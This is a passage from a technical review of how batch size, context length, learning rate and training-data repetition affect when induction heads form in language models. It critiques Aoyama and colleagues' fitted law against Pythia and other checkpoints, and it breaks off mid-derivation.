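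In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a much larger error in modern language models. They measured the critical batch size of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B using branched training, which starts several short runs, or branches, from one checkpoint. In each branch, they multiplied the batch size by some factor k and the learning rate by √k, then trained on 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose final loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch. Repeating this at many checkpoints let them track the critical batch size through training without assuming anything about gradient noise.

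In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents. Each document had 4,096 tokens, so this is about 17 million tokens per step. The simple noise scale at the same stages of training underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for OLMo 7B it didn't follow the same trend.

The early rise must occur within the first 50,000 steps, although the paper says 50,000 tokens. That many tokens is only about 12 documents, far less than one batch, and the paper numbers its checkpoints in steps. At 512 to 1,024 documents per step, 50,000 steps is 105 to 210 billion tokens. This agrees with the paper's statement elsewhere that the critical batch size of OLMo 1B reached 2,048 documents by 168 billion tokens and 4,096 by 503 billion. Anyone who took the 50,000 tokens literally would apply the plateau value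 to the whole run, including the period when induction heads form.

The measurements are also sparsest in that early period. After step 0, the first checkpoint they tested was step 1,000 for OLMo 7B and step 10,000 for OLMo 1B. The smallest batch they tried at step 0 was 64 documents, or about 262,000 tokens. That is 16 times the tokens per step in the small run by Aoyama and colleagues, so a critical size "near zero" could still have been above or below that run's batch when training began.

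The plateau is uncertain for a different reason. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) quotes a standard scaling law under which going from 500 to 502 billion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.0002, far less than the tolerance of 0.01. Late in training, the branches can therefore reveal a batch size that disturbs the model but can hardly detect one that merely wastes tokens. The branches are also short, since 2 billion tokens is only about 120 steps at 4,096 documents per step.

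Merrill and colleagues tested their measurements in a longer experiment with batch-size warmup, which starts with a small batch and enlarges it as the critical batch size grows. They trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, starting at 1,024 documents per step and doubling the batch at 168 and 503 billion tokens. At each doubling, they multiplied the learning rate by √2. After a further 50 billion tokens, over which the learning rate fell to zero, the loss was 2.543, compared with 2.549 for a run that kept the small batch. The warmup run took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run.

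A third run, which used 4,096 documents per step from the start, took 75% fewer steps and ended with a loss of 2.551. That was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's loss, even though the batch was far above the critical size for much of training. Final loss is evidently not very sensitive to these differences in batch size, so it can't show whether events in the first few billion tokens happened at the same point in all three runs. The trade-off curve implies that they would have happened at a higher token count in the large-batch run.

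*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition for where larger batches stop helping, not as an exact estimate. For forecasting, it would be safer to fit the critical batch size to pilot runs at several batch sizes, using the capability's appearance as the target.

### More data, larger critical batches

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights at batch sizes from 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens, and counted the steps each run took to reach a target loss. They fitted the counts with S = a + b/B, which is the 2018 curve with S_min = a and B_crit = b/a.

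For the smallest model, a was 1,294 and b was 2,834,258, which gives a B_crit of about 2,190 sequences. But Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more tokens than an efficient small one. By that definition, the same fit gives 745 sequences. For the largest model, the two figures are about 11,100 and 2,530. A forecaster who used their critical batch size as B_crit in the 2018 formula would understate B_crit by a factor of three to four.

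The critical batch size grew mainly with the amount of training data. When the team increased data in proportion to model size, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of the number of weights, so a model ten times larger had a critical batch size about three times larger. When they held the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the exponent was only 0.087, so a model ten times larger had a critical batch size 22% larger. Merrill and colleagues also found similar curves for their two models.

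The critical batch size measured on a small pilot model probably applies to a large one, provided both have trained on the same number of tokens. For an event expected at 2 billion tokens, the evaluator should measure the steps needed to reach a loss typical of that point in training, not the steps needed to reach the final loss of a run a hundred times longer.

### Batches that are too small

In the 2018 curve, a smaller batch always needs fewer tokens. The most data-efficient batch would then be a single example, and as Schaipp points out, this conflicts with results for AdamW, where the best batch size grows with the amount of data. Schaipp instead proposed a three-term law for the loss of a model with N weights after K steps of M tokens each:

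L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ

Schaipp fitted a law in which the loss has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps, each shrinking as that quantity grows. The fit used 246 runs, with the best learning rate for each combination of model size, batch size and data. The batch term is b/B^β, with b = 4.9 and β = 0.139, and the step term is c/S^γ, with c = 4.27 and γ = 0.182, where B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of steps. For a fixed number of training tokens D, the loss is lowest at a batch of about 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, whatever the model size.

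Solving the law for K gives the number of steps needed to reach a target loss T:

K = [(T − L₀ − a/N^α − b/M^β) / c]^(−1/γ)

If the batch is so small that the expression in brackets falls to zero, no number of steps is enough. This makes the three-term law steeper than the 2018 curve for small batches. With 10 billion tokens, the best batch is about 305,000 tokens and the run takes about 32,800 steps. By the fitted coefficients, a batch a quarter as large needs about 200,000 steps to reach the same loss, which is about six times as many. Under the 2018 curve, it would need at most four times as many. The three-term law's local exponent is −1 at the best batch size and more negative below it.

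For 1 billion tokens, the law puts the best batch at about 83,000 tokens, five times the batch in the small run described earlier. A forecast from that run to one with a larger batch could therefore fall outside the range from −1 to 0. But this is an extrapolation, because the smallest batch in Schaipp's data had about 32,000 tokens. The law also doesn't match the actual losses for the smallest and largest amounts of data, and its fitted L₀ is almost zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable. The law describes the end of complete runs, after the learning rate has decayed, but an event in the middle of a run happens at a much higher learning rate.

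Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied the part of training where the learning rate is constant. They trained models with 122 million to 1 billion weights, using batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At first, small batches needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, as the 2018 curve implies. Later the loss curves crossed, and large batches needed fewer. They replaced the critical batch size with the smallest batch size that can reach a given loss and the batch size that reaches it with the fewest tokens. Both increase during training.

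The one-step model explains why this can happen. If the learning rate ε is fixed and the curvature is 1 in every direction, the expected fall in loss is

ε|G|² × [1 − ½ε(1 + B_noise/B)]

For a small ε, this reaches zero when B falls to about ½εB_noise. As the noise scale grows, a batch that was large enough at the start can become too small for training to make any progress.

Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0006, for every batch size in these fits, whereas the 2018 theory assumes that each batch size has its own best rate. Their crossing curves therefore don't refute the theory. But the untuned learning rate can't fully explain the crossing, because Schaipp's runs used tuned rates and still showed a best batch size well above one example. The ordering predicted by the 2018 theory did hold while the loss was still high, which may be more relevant to early events.

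### Learning-rate rules

Teams that enlarge the batch usually raise the learning rate too, and the forecast depends on how they raise it. In the one-step theory, the best learning rate for SGD is ε_max/(1 + B_noise/B). When B is well below the noise scale B_noise, this rate is roughly proportional to B, so the learning rate should double when the batch doubles (the linear rule). The best rate levels off near the noise scale.

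Adam follows a different rule because it divides its update by the square root of the average squared gradient. With small batches, that divisor is mostly noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so the useful part of each step grows as √B at an unchanged learning rate. To make progress per step proportional to B, the team has to raise the learning rate by another factor of √B, which is known as the square-root rule.

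The linear rule multiplies the learning rate by 16 for a batch 16 times larger, and the square-root rule multiplies it by 4. Measurements mostly favour a rule near the square root. McCandlish and colleagues found exponents between 0.5 and 1 for Adam and a similar optimizer, depending on the task. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best learning rate grew as the 0.558 power of the batch size between 256,000 and 2 million tokens, which would multiply the rate by 4.7 for a batch 16 times larger. Aach and colleagues saw nearly identical noise-scale curves when they quadrupled the batch and doubled the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues cite a formula in which the best rate for Adam peaks when the batch size equals the noise scale and falls for larger batches.

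The trade-off curve assumes a well-chosen learning rate at every batch size, so it doesn't apply when a team changes the batch size but keeps the learning rate fixed. For that case, the reasoning behind the square-root rule suggests that with Adam and small batches, progress per step grows as √B, so the number of steps should fall as B^(−0.5). The tuned curve also has an exponent of −0.5, but only where the batch size equals the critical batch size. An exponent near −0.5 could therefore mean that the runs were close to the critical batch size, or that they were far below it and all used the same learning rate. The two explanations imply very different forecasts for larger batches, so anyone who uses a published exponent needs to know how the researchers set the learning rate.

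### How far the quadratic model holds

This theory rests on the quadratic approximation, and McCandlish and colleagues reported a result that doesn't fit it well. They searched along the direction of an actual update for the step length that would lower the loss most, and found that it was about half the length the optimizer had used. On a quadratic curve, a step twice the best length returns the loss to its starting value, so the approximation taken literally implies that training makes no progress. They interpret the result as a sign that the weights swing back and forth along a few steep directions, which dominate each update. They argue that the theory still predicts the relative speed of training at different batch sizes, and their fitted curves support this for loss.

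Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested a quadratic approximation of the loss over longer stretches of training. They trained a model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens, at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint, they trained again on the approximation and compared the result with the real run. The approximation stayed accurate for much longer late in training. From the 90% checkpoint, it predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth for another 8 to 10% of the run. From the 10% checkpoint, it did so for at most 0.3% of the run, or about 9 million tokens.

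The 2018 derivation needs the approximation to hold for only one step at a time, so it can still work if the approximation holds only over a short range. The assumption of a fixed path is more doubtful. Meterez and colleagues found that most training takes place close to the point where a higher learning rate or a smaller batch would make the local model unstable. Gradient noise sets this limit at small and medium batch sizes, and curvature sets it at large ones. Runs with different batch sizes may therefore pass through differently shaped regions of the loss, instead of following one path at different speeds. The earliest checkpoint in these tests came after 300 million tokens, whereas induction heads begin to form after about 50 million in the small run by Aoyama and colleagues.

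## Forecasting when induction heads form from batch size and context length

The trade-off curve between steps and data can't predict when a capability will appear until someone has measured that capability's critical batch size. Aoyama and colleagues avoided this measurement for induction heads by fitting a formula directly to when they formed in many training runs. A team can use the formula before training because its only inputs are batch size and context length. It gives a reasonable first estimate for small runs, but it has large errors at some settings, and its estimates become implausible for very large batches.

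### The runs behind the formula

Aoyama and colleagues, who published their results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, varied one setting at a time because testing every combination would have taken too much compute. They kept the context length at 1,024 tokens while changing the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences, and kept the batch size at 16 while changing the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They trained 18 two-layer models with 50 million weights, plus seven models with 125 million weights and seven with 350 million. Each model trained on one billion tokens of English web text.

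The three runs with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens never formed induction heads, so the researchers left them out of the fit. They added six Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, to the other 29, for a total of 35. They took the first knot in the curve of each model's best prefix-matching score as the point when its induction heads formed.

All six Pythia models used a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048. No other models in the fit have both a very large batch and a long context, so the fit includes only one such combination, repeated six times. It therefore can't show whether a larger batch has the same effect at long contexts as at short ones.

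### The law

The fitted law is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of training steps until induction heads emerge. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight-line relationship:

ln U = 13.26 − 0.37 ln B − 0.62 ln C

The researchers estimated the three numbers by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared errors in ln U. The 95% confidence intervals are −0.45 to −0.29 for the batch exponent and −0.76 to −0.47 for the context exponent. The calculations below use coefficients to four decimal places, so some results differ slightly from those calculated with the rounded law.

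Doubling the batch size multiplies the number of steps before induction heads form by 2^(−0.37), or 0.77. They form 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens, because each step uses twice as many tokens. Doubling the context length makes them form 35% earlier in steps and 31% later in tokens.

Both exponents lie between −1 and 0, as the critical-batch curve would predict for batch size. Adding tokens to each step increases the progress per step, but less than proportionally.

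The pattern appears in six settings where Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three random seeds each. The table lists the average time at which induction heads formed in each setting, converted from logarithms, beside the law's prediction.

| Batch size | Context length | Observed steps | Observed tokens | Steps from the law | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16,000 | −21% |
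| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 28 million | 6,820 | +1% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 53 million | 2,900 | −10% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 94 million | 1,900 | −34% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 1,350 | +39% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 810 | −1% |

At a context length of 1,024, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 made induction heads form in a quarter as many steps but after eight times as many tokens.

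Aoyama and colleagues also use the law to define a measure of training called token-weighted updates. Each step counts for B^0.37 × C^0.62 units, and induction heads form when the total reaches e^13.26, or about 575,000. At a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, each step counts for about 198 units, so induction heads form after about 2,900 steps. A Pythia step processes 128 times as many tokens but counts for only about seven times as many units (1,410).

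These units suggest a way to forecast when induction heads form in a run whose batch size changes. Suppose a run with a context length of 2,048 uses a batch of 256 for 300 steps, then a batch of 1,024. The first 300 steps contribute about 253,000 units. The remaining 322,000 take another 229 steps, so induction heads should form at about step 529. But Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size constant within each run, so their data don't test this use of the law.

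### How well the law fits

The paper's most prominent measure of fit is a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens at which induction heads form. This correlation makes the law look more accurate than it is. The researchers converted steps to tokens by multiplying both the prediction and the observation by B × C, which varies by a factor of about 4,000 across the 35 models. The predicted and observed token counts would therefore rise together even if the step forecasts were poor.

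This effect is strong in the six settings in the table. Predicting step 3,000 for every run explains none of the variation in steps, but the corresponding token counts, 3,000 × B × C, have a correlation of 0.98 with the observed token counts on a logarithmic scale.

As a fairer test, Aoyama and colleagues divided the 35 models into five groups of seven, fitted the law to four groups at a time, and predicted the steps at which induction heads formed in the fifth. The law captured most of the variation in the held-out models, with an R² of 0.77 to 0.93 (1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). But a held-out Pythia model usually had other Pythia models with the same settings in the fitting data, and some of the small models also shared settings, so the test is closer to interpolating between known settings than to forecasting for new ones.

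R² also doesn't measure how many steps a forecast might be off by. Across the six settings in the table, the typical error (the root mean square on a logarithmic scale) is about 27%. Variation between random seeds can't explain all of this error, since dates at the same setting had standard deviations of only 2 to 16%.

The exponents also depend on which runs are in the fit. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to the six settings alone, once for each seed, the batch exponent averaged −0.47, outside the original 95% interval. The context exponent barely changed, at −0.59. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 512 cuts the predicted number of steps before induction heads form by 72% with the original batch exponent and by 80% with the new one. The original interval is probably too narrow because ordinary least squares treats the six Pythia models as independent evidence. Formation times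 don't follow a power law very closely either, so the best-fitting exponent depends on the range of settings.

### Where larger batches stop helping

The averages over three seeds don't follow a power law, in which each doubling of the batch size would cut the number of steps before induction heads form by the same percentage. At a context length of 1,024, the exponent is −0.58 between batch sizes of 16 and 128 but only −0.13 between 128 and 512. Aoyama and colleagues noticed that induction heads formed at nearly the same step for all batch sizes beyond 128. They suggest that gradient quality saturates there, as the theory of the critical batch size predicts.

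The curve from that theory, S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B), has this kind of bend. The following fit is calculated here from the published averages and does not appear in the paper. It makes the curve pass through the observed dates at batch sizes of 16 and 512, which are 3,214 and 813 steps:

(1 + B_crit/16) / (1 + B_crit/512) = 3,214/813 = 3.95

The solution is a B_crit of about 54 sequences and an S_min of about 735 steps. The fit did not use the induction heads' formation time at batch size 128, so that time provides a small test of the fit.

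| Batch size | Observed steps | Published power law | Critical-batch curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,210 | 2,900 | 3,210 (fitted) |
| 128 | 970 | 1,350 | 1,045 |
| 512 | 810 | 810 | 810 (fitted) |
| 4,096 | no data | 375 | 745 |

At batch size 128, the curve's forecast is 8% too high and the power law's is 39% too high (34% with the rounded exponents). The two forecasts differ by a factor of two at batch size 4,096, because the curve can't fall below 735 steps while the power law keeps falling.

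This is weak evidence for the curve, since it has two parameters and there are only three points. The later checkpoints are also coarse, at 100 million tokens apart, or 763 steps at batch 128. The event at that batch size happened somewhere between steps 763 and 1,526, and both forecasts fall within that range. The figure of 970 is interpolated. The three seeds gave similar answers, but they shared the same checkpoint spacing, so all three could have the same interpolation error. Depending on where the events at batches 16 and 512 fall between their own checkpoints, B_crit ranges from 39 to 72 sequences.

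The effect of context length levels off in a similar way. At a batch size of 16, the exponent is −0.80 between contexts of 64 and 256, −0.53 between 256 and 1,024, and −0.16 between 1,024 and 2,048. The last doubling cut the steps by 11%, whereas the law predicts 35%. Checkpoint spacing can't explain this difference, because with a context of 2,048 the observed event falls between the checkpoints at 90 and 100 million tokens, while the law predicts it at 62 million.

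A longer context adds tokens to each step and contains more repeated word pairs, which give the model more opportunities to learn to copy. But it also makes the task harder, because the induction head has to find the right earlier token among more candidates. In another series of runs, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the longest contexts made induction heads form later. They suspect that the benefits of longer contexts level off while the search keeps getting harder, but they haven't tested this explanation. They say that the law may hold only before the benefits level off.

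The saturation may also explain why context has a larger exponent than batch size. The context experiments started at 512 tokens per step, where extra tokens helped a lot. The batch experiments started at 4,096 and went up to 524,288, well into the range where extra tokens helped less. The exponents are therefore not evidence that a team with a fixed number of tokens per step should always prefer longer contexts.

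### The missing learning rate

Every model the team trained had a peak learning rate of 0.0005, so the law has no learning-rate term and gives the same forecast for training at 0.0002 as at 0.001. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a paper on a family of Romanian language models, describes the same problem with its own batch-size experiment, which tested seven batch sizes at one learning rate. It cautions that the results describe pairs of batch size and learning rate, not the effect of batch size alone.

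This makes the critical batch size of 54 hard to interpret, because the critical-batch curve assumes a tuned learning rate at every batch size. With Adam at a fixed learning rate, gradient noise makes the useful part of each step proportional to 1/√(1 + B_noise/B). If the number of steps is inversely proportional to this useful part, then

S = S_min √(1 + B_noise/B)

Fitting this version to the same two end points gives a noise scale of about 460 sequences, more than eight times the other estimate. The fitted curve puts the event at about step 1,260 for a batch of 128 and step 620 for a batch of 4,096. The 1,260 figure is further from the observed average than the critical-batch curve's 1,045, but it also lies within the checkpoint gap. The published dates therefore don't show whether larger batches stop helping at about 50 sequences or at several hundred.

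The learning-rate schedule also changed with the batch size. In every small run, warmup and cosine decay spanned the same one billion tokens, which took about 61,000 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 1,900 at 512. Induction heads formed 5% of the way through the batch-16 run and 43% of the way through the batch-512 run. By then, the learning rate in the batch-512 run had fallen to about 62% of its peak, assuming it decayed to zero.

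Adding up the learning rates of all the steps before the event and dividing by the peak rate gives an equivalent number of steps at the peak rate, which makes the size of this effect easier to judge. The observed times of 3,210, 970 and 810 steps become about 2,900, 920 and 700. The levelling off remains, so the schedule doesn't account for it. In a much longer run with a batch size of 512, though, the learning rate would hardly have decayed by step 700, and the event might come somewhat earlier.

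### Pythia as a worked example

Pythia's settings give the following forecast:

ln U = 13.2630 − 0.3689 × ln 1,024 − 0.6155 × ln 2,048
ln U = 13.2630 − 2.5570 − 4.6930 = 6.0130
U = e^6.0130 ≈ 409 steps

The rounded exponents give about 390. At 2.1 million tokens per step, step 409 comes after about 860 million tokens.

In the public checkpoints, strong induction appears later, between steps 512 and 1,000, where Howe found the jump in copy advantage. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, examined checkpoints of the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights. The score for previous-token heads rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction followed within the same interval.

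Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured induction heads in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights. Xu's selectivity score divides a head's attention to the correct token by its average attention to other positions. The head that ended up strongest scored 0.2 at step 256 and 3.9 at step 512. At step 1,000, the strongest head in the model scored 125. Xu's main comparison included no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, so its list of milestones dates the first group of induction heads to about 6 billion tokens. That is roughly three times too late, because strong induction was already present at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens.

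Whether the forecast of 409 steps is wrong depends on which event it is compared with. The law predicts when the attention score starts to rise, and Xu's measurements are consistent with a rise that began between steps 256 and 512. But a test at step 409 would probably have found almost no copying. The paper's separate law for recall accuracy predicts about step 450 for Pythia, which looks too early because repeated text still gave the model almost no advantage at step 512.

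Pythia isn't an independent test of the published law, because six of the 35 models used to fit it were Pythia models. The version fitted only to the six small-model settings, which uses no Pythia data, forecasts about step 330, further from the observed range. The critical-batch curve forecasts about step 770 for a batch of 1,024 at a context of 1,024. If doubling the context reduces this by 11%, as it did at a batch of 16, the forecast becomes about step 690, which is within the observed range. This agreement is encouraging, but the range is wide enough that many other forecasts would also fall inside it.

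Warmup may explain part of the difference between Pythia and the small runs. In Biderman and colleagues' published configuration, Pythia's learning rate rises over the first 1% of training, or 1,430 steps, so induction heads formed before the learning rate peaked. In Aoyama's run with a batch of 128, warmup ended at about step 76, long before induction heads formed. Two runs with the same B and C can therefore have very different learning rates at the same early step.

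### Tests outside the fitted runs

The models that Olsson and colleagues studied are a harder test because none of them were used in the fit. Their induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is after step 2,048 at about a million tokens per step. At that batch size, the law predicts that induction heads form between steps 375 and 630, or 0.4 to 0.7 billion tokens, for any context length between 1,024 and 8,192. This is at least three times too early in steps. The critical-batch curve, which levels off at 735 steps, is also much too early.

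Aoyama and colleagues summarize the same earlier results as a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens. If that range is correct, the law's prediction would still be too early. The models differed from the small runs in both training data and training setup, so the comparison can't show which difference delayed the formation of induction heads. It does show that matching the batch size and context length isn't enough to predict the timing in one training setup from the timing in another.

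OLMo and OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only some of its weights, are less useful for this purpose. According to Xu, their public checkpoints begin at 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, after the law predicts induction heads will form in each model. OLMo does show that the measured formation date can depend heavily on how many heads are required. Xu's test detected one of the final model's three induction heads at the first checkpoint, but didn't detect three induction heads at once until 23 billion tokens.

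Architecture can also change when induction heads form, even if B and C stay the same. The small models that Aoyama and colleagues trained learn a separate vector for each position in the text, whereas Pythia encodes position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Li trained small two-layer models of both kinds. When training penalized any asymmetry in the matrix that sets a head's attention, the models with learned positions took 2.9 times as long to form induction heads. Under the published law, an 18-fold reduction in batch size would cause the same delay. No ordinary training run imposes this penalty, but the result shows that the constant 13.26 holds only for particular architectures.

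### Whether model size matters

Aoyama and colleagues dropped model size from their regression because it had no significant effect. The estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model ten times larger could form induction heads from 26% earlier to 33% later. For the mean rank of the correct token, the interval runs from 15% earlier to more than twice as late. These results are compatible with no effect, but also with one large enough to matter when choosing checkpoints.

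All the evidence for models with more than 350 million weights comes from Pythia, whose public checkpoints can't show when between steps 512 and 1,000 an induction head formed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also found that abilities tended to develop at about the same number of tokens in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, but it used the same checkpoints.

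Biderman and colleagues also used smaller learning rates for larger models, from a peak of 0.001 at 70 million weights to 0.00012 at 6.9 billion. If larger models form induction heads sooner and lower learning rates delay them, the two effects could partly cancel out, and the regression could show no effect of size even though size mattered.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, dealt with the checkpoint problem by retraining the four smallest Pythia models with the official settings, data order and random seeds, but saving checkpoints much more often. For one induction head in each model, they identified a window that ended when the head's attention score leveled off at about 0.4 to 0.5.

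| Model size | End of window for the induction head | End of window for the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | step 1,999 | step 1,199 |
| 31 million | step 1,199 | step 1,099 |
| 70 million | step 999 | step 899 |
| 160 million | step 799 | step 699 |

The law predicts step 409 for all four models because they have the same batch size and context length. Part of the difference arises because the law predicts the start of the rise, while these windows end near its top. That can't explain why the smallest model took 2.5 times as long as the largest. The 14- and 31-million-weight models are smaller than any in the law's data, so the clearest effect of size is outside its range. Between 70 and 160 million weights, which the law covers, the end of the window moved only 20% earlier. The larger model's window ended earlier despite its lower peak learning rate.

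These dates are approximate because Chen and colleagues chose the windows to select training data for analysis and rounded them to hundreds of steps. They also followed only one head of each type per model. Even so, the results are a reason not to apply the law to models much smaller than 50 million weights. An evaluator who uses a very small pilot to schedule checkpoints for a larger run should expect the pilot's induction heads to form late.

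In the retrained run of the 160-million-weight model, the induction head had reached its stable level by step 799, so the evaluator no longer has to consider the whole gap up to step 1,000.

### Very large batches

A run with a batch of 4,096 sequences and a context of 8,192 tokens processes 33.6 million tokens per step. Each setting is only four times Pythia's. The law predicts that induction heads would form at about step 104, after 3.5 billion tokens.

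A run of 10 trillion tokens at these settings would take about 298,000 steps. If warmup covered the first 1%, it would last about 2,980 steps. At step 104, the learning rate would be 3.5% of its peak, and the steps so far would add up to less than two steps at the peak rate. Under Adam, that is too little to move the weights far from their random starting values. By the same calculation, Pythia had completed the equivalent of 92 peak-rate steps by step 512 and 350 by step 1,000.

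If the new run needed as many full-rate steps as Pythia, induction heads would form between about steps 740 and 1,440, or between 25 and 48 billion tokens. This estimate is rough because it ignores any benefit from the larger batch and assumes that the peak learning rate has the same effect in both runs. With a shorter warmup, induction heads would form earlier. But the estimate is 7 to 14 times later than the law's forecast, and the law has no term for warmup that could reduce the difference.

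## Correcting the forecast for the training data

The batch and context law has no term for the training text. But an induction head only lowers the loss if tokens recur and the same tokens tend to follow them, and how often this happens varies between corpora. The law is based mostly on models trained on a single web corpus, CC-100. Before applying it to another corpus, an evaluator needs to know whether induction heads will form at all, and whether the different text would make them form earlier or later.

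### Frequency and reliability

Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two numbers. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability, P_B, is the share of these repeated tokens whose next token is the same as before.

In the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all appeared earlier, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. Copying the token that followed the first occurrence gives the right answer after the second A and the second E, which are again followed by B and F. It fails after the second B, which is followed by E instead of C, and the last F counts as a miss because nothing follows it. Copying therefore works for two of the four repeated tokens, so the reliability is 0.5.

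In their first test, the researchers varied the share of 64-token natural-text passages that contained any repeated pair. Induction heads never formed when the share was 30%. At higher shares, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on the step at which the rise began.

Under a threshold rule, the date would be later, because a score that climbs half as fast takes twice as long to reach the threshold once it starts rising.

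### Where induction heads stop forming

To control frequency and reliability separately, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of CC-100. They trained 60 two-layer models with a context of 64 tokens, one for each combination of ten frequencies (0.01 to 0.9) and six reliabilities (0.1 to 0.9). They then fitted a formula to the best prefix-matching score in each trained model:

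score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln P_A + 1.251 ln P_B + 2.322))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when its input is zero. Setting the input to zero gives the boundary between texts that produce induction heads and texts that don't:

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
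| 0.9 | 0.16 |

The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. Induction heads did form at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, slightly below the line.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads form when frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9, but not when the two values are swapped, even though 9% of tokens lead into a repeated pair in both cases. With the swapped values, a model that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten.

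The boundary doesn't work for natural text. At a context of 64 tokens, CC-100 has a frequency of 0.173 and a reliability of only 0.071. Induction heads form even though the formula requires a reliability of 0.30 at that frequency. Part of the gap arises because the artificial sequences contained repetition only in their second half, so their average frequency was about half the stated value. Correcting for this lowers the required reliability only to about 0.23.

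A more likely explanation is that the artificial text gave every token the same reliability. In a news story, the same surname may follow a first name almost every time, while the word after "the" keeps changing. An average of 7% can therefore include some pairs that repeat very reliably. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of language. In CC-100 itself, the limit seems to lie between a context of 32 tokens, where average reliability is 5%, and one of 64 tokens, where it is 7%. Induction heads were very weak at best with 32 tokens.

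Other properties of the text matter mainly near the boundary. In another experiment, with fully synthetic text, Aoyama and colleagues compared different distributions of token frequency, with and without groups of tokens that behave alike, as nouns or verbs do. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the most language-like version, which had such groups and a few very common tokens among many rare ones. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, these properties made no difference as long as each token's probability depended on the token before it.

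Whether a model learns to copy also depends on what else it could learn. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a small attention network to label an item after seeing eight other items with their labels. The network could copy the label of a matching item or memorize each class's label. Copying became more common when there were more classes to memorize and when matching items appeared more often in the context. When some training sequences used randomly drawn items, so that a match was no longer guaranteed, the network always ended up memorizing.

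The timing doesn't seem to depend on a few special documents. Chen and colleagues found that the training examples with the most influence on an induction head were spread evenly through training, even though the head's score rose abruptly. The head kept developing when they masked 95% of the examples in the window where it formed. So it is reasonable to describe a corpus by its average statistics, although average reliability alone is too crude a measure.

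### Why the plateau lasts so long

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) derives how training data affects when a capability appears, using a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model receives C random vectors with d entries each and must output a fixed linear function of the last one, so it has to learn which vector to attend to and what function to apply to it.

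Two numbers describe its progress. The first, w, measures how far the output weights have moved towards the correct function. The second, a, is the attention score of the relevant vector minus that of the others. Both start at zero, so the relevant vector initially gets only 1/C of the attention.

Neither number can grow quickly without the other. The output weights learn slowly because the relevant vector is a small part of what reaches them, and attention can't improve until the output weights have learned something. Close to the start, for large C and d, the equations simplify to

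dw/dt = λ(1 + a)

da/dt = λw

where λ = 1/(C√d). Training time t is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate, for plain gradient descent with small steps. The solution is w = sinh(λt) and a = cosh(λt) − 1. The loss, as a share of its starting value, is then 1 − λ sinh(2λt). It has fallen by a fraction ε when

t = ½ C√d × arcsinh(ε C√d) ≈ ½ C√d × ln(2ε C√d)

The formula here uses C√d, whereas the paper's main formula uses √(dC) and its appendix contains both forms. Ignoring the logarithm, a context four times as long makes the plateau four times as long under C√d but only twice as long under √(dC). The linearized equations lead to C√d, which agrees with the researchers' simulations, where the fitted plateau length was 1.51 × C^0.99 × d^0.49.

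The derivation gets the scaling right but overestimates the length. With C = 256 and d = 64, it gives about 8,300 units of training time for an 80% fall in loss, whereas the law fitted to the simulations gives about 2,800. The linear approximation fails before the plateau ends because attention grows exponentially with a. The following correction is calculated here and does not appear in the paper. Keeping the exponential gives

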